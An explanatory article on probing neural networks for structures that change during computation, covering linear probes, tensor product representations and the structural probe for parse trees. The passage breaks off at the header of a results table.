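# Probing neural networks for structures that grow, shrink and change during computation

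## What a probe reads and what a changing structure asks of it

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it computes. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its intermediate numbers, and trains a second, much smaller model (the probe) to predict some chosen property of the input from them. If the probe also succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about the property. Much of the early work on language looked for properties with a single label or value, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a sentence. But parsing a sentence, following a story or evaluating a formula means building a structure from parts that appear, merge and vanish along the way. Such a structure is difficult to probe because its shape changes while the probe's shape is fixed.

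### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

Most current probing work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. The model's layers update these lists one layer after another. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation vector, and all of a model's activation vectors have the same length, typically a few thousand numbers.

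Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position on its own. Both compute an update and add it to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, the vector at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

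where h′_ℓ stands for the vector after the attention update. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The running total at a position is the residual stream. At the top of the stack the model multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and so a prediction of the next one.

A linear probe takes one activation vector h and computes

logits = Wh + b

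W is a table of learned numbers with one row per possible answer, and b adds a learned number to each answer's score. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score, or logit. For a numerical property, W needs only one row, and the probe's output is the estimate. Training changes W and b but leaves the network frozen.

The researcher supplies the list of answers a probe can give. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes probes under concept-based interpretability, which starts from a concept that the network might use and looks for it. Reverse engineering instead takes the network apart and then tries to establish what the pieces do. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, learn a large dictionary of directions from activation vectors without labels. To probe for a structure, a researcher therefore has to specify in advance what its parts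 are and when each of them exists. Researchers can look up parts of speech in a grammar book, but they have to guess the parts and timing of a computation that nobody has observed.

### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a vector, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may detect something that only correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to fit patterns.

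To test for use, researchers intervene: they change activations during a run and watch the output. Amnesic probing removes what the probe found. If w is the direction that a two-way probe reads, the method replaces h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the run continue. Worse performance suggests that the network relied on the removed information. Unchanged performance proves less, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Activation patching swaps information in. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves the vector at a chosen layer and position, then runs it on a second input with the saved vector in place of its own. If the output moves towards what the first input would have produced, the vector carried something the network uses. A narrower version copies across only the component that the probe reads.

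A probe can read information from a direction in a model's activations that the model uses for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a readout that scores each vocabulary word by the average effect an activation vector has on the model's present and later output. They gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, with several kinds of task, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates for all of them. Then they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model now named the language as French, and when asked about a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. The model must also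 have represented the language elsewhere to continue in Spanish, so the result covers only one decodable direction and doesn't settle how the model uses its other information about Spanish.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) suggests a mechanism that could routinely produce such gaps. If attention copies a feature v from one token to the next through a matrix A, the next token's vector contains Av. A probe trained at that token learns Av and predicts well, while the layers above may depend mostly on the original v. The best vector for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best one for controlling it, as several studies cited in the paper had already reported.

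### A computation whose parts come and go

The expression (3 + 4) × 2 can be drawn as a tree with five parts: a multiplication at the top, an addition and a 2 below it, and a 3 and a 4 below the addition. Evaluating the addition replaces it, the 3 and the 4 with a 7, which leaves three parts. Evaluating the multiplication then leaves only the 14. The 7 appears in neither the original expression nor the answer.

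Something like this happens inside language models. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model, 8,547 expressions with three operands, many of them in exactly this form. It answered 4,401 correctly. On those they applied the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from an earlier layer by the unembedding matrix as though it came from the top layer. In 63.6% of these cases, the intermediate result was at some point the highest-scoring token, always between layers 16 and 27.

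Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the intermediate value, and these did well from just after the bottom layer onwards. The gap between layer 0 and layer 16 is somewhat suspect, because a sum is a linear function of its operands. If a vector holds the 3 and the 4 along separate directions, a linear probe can output 7 by doing the addition itself, and the network may add them much later or not at all. They take the early success as a sign that the model already encodes the intermediate value, but for the sums, at least, the probe result alone can't establish that.

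Suppose a researcher wants to read the whole tree and not only the 7. Giving W one row for every possible tree quickly becomes impractical. There are 2 ways to bracket three operands, 5 ways to bracket four, and 4,862 ways to bracket ten, even before counting different operators and numbers. Any finite list of trees also omits expressions with more operands than its largest tree.

Probing for each feature of the tree separately also loses how the parts are arranged. For example, (3 + 4) × 2 and (3 + 2) × 4 contain the same symbols but equal 14 and 20. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same sum whichever animal is on top. A network that handles such cases correctly must encode each part's role, for instance with a tensor product representation, which multiplies each part's vector by a vector for its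 role before adding the results. Probes that only detect whether each part is present will miss this information even when the network encodes it.

Three demands follow, and they give a standard for judging any method that claims to read a structure of this kind.

One question is whether the method works with a larger *number* of parts than it was trained on. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained a probe to label each operator as evaluated first or second, and it made no errors on held-out expressions. All of those expressions had two operators, though, and the probe has no label for a third.

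*Identity* concerns whether the method can tell that a part is the same one after a step. The first step in evaluating (3 + 4) × 7 gives 7 × 7. The left operand changes from a sum to a 7 but keeps its place. It also now has the same content as the right operand, so a probe that only detects the presence of a 7 cannot distinguish the two. If a network marks roles with matrices, as in the scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, the two 7s might lie along different directions, and a probe trained on one would then miss the other. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks behave this way.

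A good readout should track *change* as parts are created, deleted and rearranged. Once the 14 exists, the readout should stop reporting the 7 as part of the current structure. Deletion is the hard case because old information often stays decodable after it stops mattering.

### Vectors that stay as they were

Deletion is hard in a left-to-right transformer because later tokens cannot revise the vectors already computed for earlier tokens. Attention at each position draws only on that position and the ones before it, so a change to the vector at position t can affect only position t and later positions.

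Drop the brackets from the running example to see the consequence. In 3 + 4 × 2 the 4 belongs with the 2, and in 3 + 4 − 2 it belongs with the 3. The two expressions are identical up to the 4, so the network computes identical vectors there, at every layer. No probe placed on the 4 can tell the two groupings apart, however good it is. Any correction has to show up at a later position, in the layers above that one. Within a single position a higher layer can cancel what a lower one wrote, but only by adding its negative to the running total, and the lower layer's vector remains as it was, available to the attention of later positions. A researcher who probes every position will therefore collect old and new states side by side and must decide which vectors count as the current one. (Models such as BERT, in which every position attends to the whole sentence, escape this restriction.)

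Recurrent networks, the older design, overwrite their state. They read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update is

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

where h̃_t is a candidate for the new state, ⊙ multiplies number by number, and z_t holds values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. Where z_t is close to 0 the old content is gone. There is never any doubt about which vector is current, but everything the network still needs has to fit inside it.

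Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, probed such a network, with a state of 15 numbers, on nested additions and subtractions. They described two procedures it might be following. The recursive one finishes each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished results on a stack, a pile that grows with the depth of nesting. The cumulative one keeps a running total for the whole expression and a record of whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive procedure should hold −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative one 6. A linear probe applied at every step can test which value the network's state contains.

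The probe's readings matched the cumulative procedure much better than the recursive one. On expressions with nine numbers, two more than the longest in the network's training, they correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52. The probe therefore did fairly well on number, although both targets were single values at each step, so it did not have to read the stack itself. It did less well on change. The true running total jumps when a number arrives and then stays constant through brackets and operators, whereas the probe's reading drifted at every step. The probe also did badly on expressions that nest to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative procedure. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only approximates that procedure.

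### Getting around the fixed shape

One way to read a structure of unknown size is to apply the same small probe to every part, or to every pair of parts. The number of readings then grows with the input, while W stays fixed. The structural probe, for example, uses the vectors of two words to estimate how far apart they are in a sentence's parse tree. This approach needs a vector for each part, though, and the 7 in the running example has no token of its own. It may not be at the closing bracket, even though the network has seen 3 + 4 by then. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that on a wide range of mental arithmetic, a model can keep high accuracy when it computes only at the last token, in late layers, after a few middle layers have passed it information from the other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.5 on ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 +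 7. At the final token, 21 reached the top of their readout first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 came up only in the last layers. Their patching experiments pointed to the same depths. A method that reads only one part per position will miss parts that appear one after another at the same position.

Another option is to train one probe for each role (left operand, operator and right operand). This handles the case of two 7s, because each reading is tied to a role. But the list of roles is again fixed, so an expression nested one level deeper than those in training has roles with no probe, unless the researcher can infer the next probe from the existing ones.

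The remaining option replaces the probe with a decoder whose output can grow, usually a language model that writes its answer as text. Barez and colleagues describe two designs. Patchscopes copies an activation vector into a second prompt, written so that the model's continuation describes the vector's content. LatentQA fine-tunes a model on triples of activation, question and answer, so that it can answer new questions about new vectors. Neither design limits the answer to a particular number of parts. But the decoder can do far more computation of its own than a linear probe can. It may recover the original input from the vector and infer the answer from that, a failure that Barez and colleagues report as severe and common in existing systems of this kind. For example, a decoder that recovers "(3 + 4) × 2" can report 7 as an intermediate value even if the network never computed it.

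## How a fixed-length vector can hold a structure of parts

The simplest way to store several things in one vector is to add up their vectors. In an example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The sum does not preserve the arrangement of the words, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector.

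One fix is to give each combination of word and position its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. With 10,000 words and 20 positions, that takes 200,000 vectors. Because they are unrelated, learning how a network stores cats-as-subject doesn't help find cats-as-object. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, need only 10,020 vectors, one for each word and one for each position.

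### Binding a part to its place

In a tensor product representation, or TPR, each part of a structure has a filler vector f for its content and a role vector r for its place. To bind the two, multiply every number in f by every number in r and lay out the results in a table (the outer product, or tensor product, f ⊗ r). The tables for all the parts then add up to a single table:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

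Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. For each role j, find a vector u_j whose dot product with r_j is 1 and whose dot product with every other role vector is 0. Multiplying the table by u_j cancels every part except the one in role j:

T u_j = f_j

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate the formula with the sequence 2, 1, 7. The vectors here are small and arbitrary.

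| Position | Item | Filler vector | Role vector | Unbinding vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Second | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Third | 7 | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The three outer products add up to a table with rows (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1). We can read the second item by taking the dot product of each row with (0, 1, −1). The results, 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, form (1, 0), the vector for the digit 1. No single number in the table belongs to that digit alone. For instance, the digits 1 and 7 each contribute half of the 2 in the top row.

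Swapping the first two items means adding (1, −1) ⊗ (0, −1, 0), the difference between their fillers times the difference between their roles. The rows become (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and unbinding the first position now gives (1, 0), the digit 1.

Deletion takes more work. Subtracting the second item's outer product leaves the rows (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Unbinding the second position now gives (0, 0), and the other two positions read as before, so the table encodes 2, a gap and 7. To get the two-item list 2, 7, the 7 must also move from the third position to the second, which makes the rows (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). In a longer list, every item after the deleted one would have to move forward one position.

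Unbinding is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of three numbers allow at most three independent roles. In the example, a fourth role of (0, 1, 0) would equal the second role minus the first, so anything in fourth place would also be added to the second reading and subtracted from the first. Approximate unbinding can still work with more roles than this, but with some interference.

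### What variable size costs

The number of roles and the damage caused by a deletion both depend on how positions are defined. McCoy and colleagues compare five definitions, called role schemes, on lists of letters. The table applies each scheme to the list Q M Z C and shows what happens when M is deleted.

| Role scheme | Roles in Q M Z C | Roles in Q Z C | Letters with a new role | Roles for lists of up to 6 |
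| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Z, C | 6 |
| Right-to-left | 4th-last, 3rd-last, 2nd-last, last | 3rd-last, 2nd-last, last | Q | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | Q, Z, C | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | #\_M, Q\_Z, M\_C, Z\_# | #\_Z, Q\_C, Z\_# | Q, Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | all "present" | all "present" | none | 1 |

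The bidirectional scheme defines a letter's role by the number of letters on each side of it, so a list of length n uses n roles that no other length uses, and lists of one to six letters need 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 roles. Deletion is most disruptive under this scheme because every surviving letter changes its role. If a probe decoded Z from role (2,1) before the deletion, that role is empty afterward, but a probe trained to output only letters will still output one.

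If roles are based on neighbours, deleting a letter from a long list would change only the roles of the letters next to it. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) calls these contextual roles, as opposed to positional ones, and builds them out of smaller pieces. For example, the role "between Q and Z" is itself a binding of Q to "before Z". However, the number of roles grows with the alphabet (27 × 27 = 729 for 26 letters, counting the list's edge as a symbol), and two letters with the same neighbours share a role.

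Trees need much larger vectors than lists. If a role is a path from the top, such as "left child of the right child", a binary tree with k levels has 2^k − 1 possible positions. The expression (3 + 4) × 2 fills five of the seven positions in a three-level tree. An expression with ten operands has only 19 parts, but some ways of bracketing it go ten levels deep, so a scheme that covers them all needs 1,023 roles. To recover every role exactly with a linear readout, a vector needs at least as many numbers as there are roles multiplied by the length of a filler. With fillers of just four numbers, that is 4,092, which barely fits in a vector of 4,096. An eleventh operand raises the minimum to 8,188. Lists of up to six items, with the same fillers and bidirectional roles, need 84 numbers.

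This limit applies to exact, linear recovery of any possible tree. A network can use a shorter vector if it only has to represent a few tree shapes or if some error is acceptable.

*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) describes how a finished TPR can be the filler of another role. Two role vectors, "left" and "right", are then enough for a tree of any depth, and a researcher who can unbind each of them can read deeper positions by unbinding repeatedly, with no new training. But each level of nesting multiplies the size of the table by the length of a role vector. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels would take around ten million units, which corresponds to multiplying by about 25 at each level. The paper's own scheme keeps the vector at a fixed length, and collisions between stored items limit the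 depth instead.

### Other ways to combine vectors

An activation vector is a list and T is a table, usually a bigger one than the list has room for. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the literature since Smolensky as tricks for getting around this. One of them, circular convolution, compresses the n × n table for a pair of vectors back to n numbers and accepts that the reconstruction will be approximate. Another uses vectors of zeros and ones. To bind x and y, it shuffles the entries of y in a fixed way P and adds the result to x modulo 2:

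r = x ⊕ P(y)

Given r and either of the two, a simple calculation recovers the other. This needs very long vectors to work well.

Their survey treats binding by matrices as the more natural fit for transformers. Each role has a fixed matrix, and the pair (x, y) becomes

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random, the vectors Av and Bv for the same feature v point in nearly unrelated directions, so a dot product with Av tests for v in the first place and a dot product with Bv tests for it in the second. The scheme extends to trees. A parent node with children c₁ and c₂ gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, and applying the same rule at every level gives the left child of a right child a different matrix product from the right child of a left child. The vector never gets longer, but every added part makes the readings noisier. Attention layers do something similar when they add transformed copies of other tokens'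 vectors to the residual stream, though their matrices have low rank and nothing keeps the results apart. (If networks do work this way, a search for features may find the same concept several times over, once per role.)

Other mechanisms in the survey spread a relation over several tokens. One token's vector might be a fixed linear function of another's, or it might contain the other token's position as a pointer. The two vectors might also contain matching identifiers, an idea that matters for tracking entities. A probe that looks at one vector at a time can miss all of these.

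The single-vector schemes are much less different than they look. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) proves that any binding operation that respects addition is a linear function of the tensor product. Matrix binding shows why. Flatten T into a list, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

h = W vec(T) + b

For any fixed role, a filler f then contributes some matrix times f to h, which is matrix binding. This adjustable version of the TPR therefore covers most of the single-vector proposals. McCoy and colleagues point out that these include all the major ones in the tradition that grew out of Smolensky's proposal. Because the formula is so general, it is good for testing whether a network uses *some* scheme of this kind but poor for identifying which one.

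### Fitting the formula to trained networks

McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks produce vectors of this form even though nobody designs them to compute tensor products. In their method, DISCOVER, the researcher saves a trained network's vectors for many inputs and describes each input as a set of filler-role pairs. The researcher then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the saved vectors. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's own vector with the formula's output and runs the rest of the network on it. The score is the share of test inputs for which the whole output is still correct.

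This is a harder test than probing because the substitute has to supply everything the rest of the network uses, while a probe can succeed by reading only a small part of a vector.

They began with ten gated recurrent units trained to reverse lists of one to six letters. With bidirectional roles, the substitute vectors gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, as one might expect for reversal. They then added two tasks (copying a list, and interleaving letters from its two ends) and three more kinds of network, including a transformer whose decoder could see only the first token's vector, so that a single vector had to hold the whole list. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of task and network, and over 99% in the rest. Neighbouring-letter roles did worse throughout,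 even though there were 729 of them, so the good fits aren't just due to having more numbers to adjust. The bag-of-words scheme fitted well when the task was alphabetical sorting, for which the original order is irrelevant.

The lists varied in length, so this is some evidence on number, within a maximum of six. It doesn't show that the networks distinguish 21 roles, because the bidirectional scheme includes both one-directional schemes as special cases and would also fit a network that counts only from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that finding out which distinctions the network makes would require paring down the fitted model. They didn't do this, since they wanted to know whether any TPR would fit. Which distinctions the network makes matters a good deal for deletion, because a network that counts only from the left would leave Q's role unchanged when M is deleted.

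The researcher also has to devise the role scheme. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, relaxed this requirement with a variant called ROLE, which learns the roles itself. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task of translating commands into sequences of actions. The learned structure closely approximated the network's vectors, and edits based on it changed the output as predicted.

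### Sentences and code in language models

In large language models, McCoy and colleagues first looked at the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, hypothesizing that the model gathers information about the whole sentence there. They tested seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each, they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone, then gave it the TPR's approximation of that vector instead.

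On sentences of the form "The spy helped the poet", both the real vectors and the approximations gave perfect reconstructions. On lists of three to five nouns, approximations using bidirectional roles did nearly as well as the real vectors. The harder condition used sentences of varying structure, with subordinate clauses, conjunctions and passives, and the transformer typically reconstructed more than half of them exactly from the real vectors. Bidirectional roles beat roles taken from the parse tree by a wide margin, which suggests that the vectors at the full stop mostly record word order rather than a parse.

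The TPR approximations often worked better than the model's original vectors. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the transformer reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the original vectors and 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the TPR formula cleans it up. That seems plausible, but the formula starts from the correct list of words and roles, so it can restore detail that the model's vector has lost or blurred. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much the model stores.

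This experiment also leaves open whether the language models use the structure, since a newly trained transformer did the reading. A further experiment therefore tested GPT-OSS itself on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. It replaced the model's vectors with TPR approximations at every token of the task input, in all 25 layers analysed. The best scheme treated each token's vector as a record of that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

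The Python task comes closest to a structure of variable shape. Each prompt defined two functions and two lists of one to three letters, and the model had to apply one of the functions to one of the lists and give the result. A role here might be "second letter of the list stored in x", but the fillers are always words or symbols from the prompt. For −2 + 3 × −4, the study's formula has a place for the 3 but none for the intermediate result, −12. The study therefore describes how a model stores a structure it is given, but doesn't cover the structures it builds itself.

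### Moving a word to another role

If the model's vectors are sums of bound pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change its behaviour predictably. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS with sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the vectors for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added those for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then rewrote the sentence in the present tense as though the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8% of the time. Moving a letter from one Python list to another, which shortens one list and lengthens the other, worked 95.0% of the time. The average over 31 types of edit, including changes of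 filler, was 90.3%.

These results are much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the fitted vectors predicted the model's behavior after changes to its state. A further experiment tested whether the edits were just shuffling word positions. Edits that respected sentence structure worked, while those that followed only linear order mostly failed.

When McCoy and colleagues changed a filler, editing the vectors at that word's own token was nearly enough. To change a role, they also had to edit the records of the word at other tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially when they didn't. Information about a word's place is therefore spread across the text. A left-to-right transformer can't go back and correct those records as an experimenter can, so when a later word changes the role of an earlier one, the outdated records remain.

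### Combinations the fit never saw

In all of these fits, if the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can map each filler-role pair to any vector, so the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object need not be related. The formula is then effectively the catalogue of 200,000 unrelated vectors, and a good fit shows only that the vector for the whole structure is the sum of the vectors for its parts.

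To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the TPR. For example, the fitting data might contain C in many places but never third, and the test then used lists with C third. They compared the results with a guesser that knows which letters are left over and which places are empty but not how to match them. With n unseen pairs, this guesser is right one time in n!, or one in six for three pairs. In the letter networks, every combination except the transformer trained on interleaving averaged well above the guesser's accuracy for the larger numbers of unseen pairs. Accuracy was also higher than the guesser's for the full-stop vectors of all the language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task but arithmetic. As a control, they built networks with and without systematic binding, and the method generalised only on the ones that had it.

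The networks themselves had been trained on the withheld pairs, so the test shows that their vectors for familiar combinations follow a common pattern, not that they can handle new combinations. Networks often fail on new combinations, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that some may build compositional vectors only for combinations in their training data.

This also does not explain how networks produce the vectors. Most networks have no component that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that these networks contain a hidden one.

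### A linear probe as unbinding

What does all this imply for probes? Zhang and McCoy show that if a network's vectors have the form h = W vec(T) + b, a linear probe for any role follows from the formula, with no further training. First subtract b from h and apply W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, to recover the table. Then multiply the table by u_j to get the filler in role j. Finally, take the dot product of the result with every known filler vector (the rows of a matrix F) to get a score for each possible answer. All three steps are linear, so they collapse into a single probe:

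W_probe = F (u_jᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺

b_probe = −W_probe b

where I is the identity matrix. Probes for different roles differ only in u_j. A sparse autoencoder's features follow from the same formula in a similar way.

Zhang and McCoy tried this on recurrent networks that copy or reverse six digits. They also tried it on three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, and three language models, using sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in the recurrent networks' vectors, and replacing a network's own vector with the formula's output preserved 99.97% of the answers on average. The formula accounted for 90 to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, but only 64 to 74% in the language models' vectors at the full stop, even though the sentences were simple.

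The constructed probes were usually almost as accurate as trained ones. An exception was the subject in ModernBERT, an embedding model, where a trained probe scored 99.3% and the constructed one 89.6%. Both kinds also tended to do poorly on the same cases. In the gated recurrent unit trained to reverse digits, a trained probe identified the first digit 58.7% of the time and the constructed one 57.3%. Yet the network reversed every test sequence correctly, and replacing its vector with the fitted formula's output caused almost no errors. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network clearly has, even when the vector is close to a TPR. One possible reason is that the first digit's contribution is small, and inverting W amplifies whatever the formula left out.

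Zhang and McCoy suggest that the different probes may all draw on the same filler vectors. But the loophole above applies here too. Their sentences use 82 words and three roles, while their filler vectors have at least 128 numbers and their role vectors at least 4, which is enough for every word-role pair to get an unrelated vector. An exploratory test showed generalisation to withheld pairs, which is better evidence of sharing than the probe scores are.

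In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found a similar relation in a network trained on the board game Othello. Earlier work had read the state of the board with separate linear probes. Lee and colleagues trained one probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that binds them, and could recover the separate linear probes from its parameters. Othello suits this approach because the board always has 64 squares, so adding or flipping a disc changes the fillers but not the roles.

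Zhang and McCoy also deliberately kept their structures fixed, using six digits or one sentence pattern, so that they could be fairly sure which features to expect. They leave more variable structures, such as syntax trees, to future work. For now, the derivation gives a probe only for roles in the fitted formula. A TPR fitted to six digits has no vector for the seventh position, so the probe can't unbind it. Roles built from smaller roles could supply that vector, but McCoy and colleagues fitted only fixed lists of separate roles and name recursive roles as a possible extension.

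## Reading a finished tree from word vectors

The structural probe estimates only how many steps separate two words in a sentence's parse tree, so it needs no list of roles. Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed it for dependency trees in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word, its head.

Words that are close together in these trees are often far apart in the sentence. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence, but it is the chef who is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is closer to "was" than "store" is.

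### One matrix for every pair of words

The probe consists of a single table of learned numbers, B. For two words with activation vectors h_i and h_j, it subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers:

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B until this squared distance comes close to the number of links between the two words in the tree, d_T(i, j). For a sentence of n words, the error is

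(1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

and the training procedure minimises the sum of these errors over all sentences in a corpus of hand-parsed text. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

The researcher builds a minimum spanning tree from the distances by going through all pairs of words, from the closest to the furthest, and linking each pair unless the link would close a loop. For n words this always produces a tree with n − 1 links, even if the vectors are random. Getting a tree is therefore no evidence that the network had one, so the researcher looks for that evidence in how well the links match the human parse.

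The links still have no direction. To give them direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's own transformed vector, ‖Bh_i‖², matches the word's depth, its number of steps from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

Take "the chef cooked pasta". The root is "cooked", "chef" and "pasta" attach to it, and "the" attaches to "chef". Suppose that after multiplication by B the four words have these coordinates:

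- cooked (0, 0, 0)
- chef (1, 0, 0)
- the (1, 1, 0)
- pasta (0, 0, 1)

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Links in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chef, cooked | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the, chef | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| pasta, cooked | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| the, cooked | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| chef, pasta | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| the, pasta | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

All six distances match. The three pairs at distance 1 are the three links, so the spanning tree is correct. The root happens to be at the origin, so the squared lengths (0, 1, 2 and 1) also give the correct depths. One matrix could therefore give both distances and depths in this example.

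The example works because each link has its own axis. Going from "the" to "pasta" takes one step along each of three perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras the squares of the steps add up to the squared distance. Unsquared distances can't match the number of links in every tree. If a word has three neighbours, each would have to be 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other two neighbours. Every pair of neighbours would then have to be on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible with three. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason open. The geometry is probably at least part of it.

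Because each link needs its own axis, an exact match for n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning varied the number of rows in B and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128, which is enough to fit trees of 65 or 129 words exactly. Most sentences are much shorter. A long program would not fit exactly, although the spanning tree can still be correct when the distances are quite inaccurate.

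### From "pasta" to "pasta sauce"

Now add a word: "the chef cooked pasta sauce". The thing cooked is the sauce, so "sauce" attaches to "cooked" and "pasta" attaches to "sauce". The distance from "pasta" to each of the three older words grows by one, while the distances among those three stay as they were. The cheapest way to achieve this is to put "sauce" where "pasta" used to be and move "pasta" one step along a new, fourth axis:

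- cooked (0, 0, 0, 0)
- chef (1, 0, 0, 0)
- the (1, 1, 0, 0)
- sauce (0, 0, 1, 0)
- pasta (0, 0, 1, 1)

"Pasta" is now 1 from "sauce", 2 from "cooked", 3 from "chef" and 4 from "the", as the tree requires. Only one of the old vectors had to move.

In BERT, a word's vector can move when a later word is added, but in a left-to-right model it can't. There, "pasta" and "cooked" stay at distance 1 after "sauce" is added, so the distance between them must be wrong in at least one of the two sentences. The spanning tree may still be correct, even with several wrong distances. If "sauce" lands halfway between them, at (0, 0, 0.5), its squared distance to each is 0.25, and the algorithm correctly links "cooked" to "sauce" and "sauce" to "pasta" before it reaches the pair "cooked" and "pasta".

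### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested two networks, BERT and ELMo (a recurrent language model from 2018), on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with human-made parses. As baselines, they used vectors that contain information useful to a parser but have not been trained to combine words.

| Source of the vectors | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distance | Root identified |
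| --- | --- | --- | --- |
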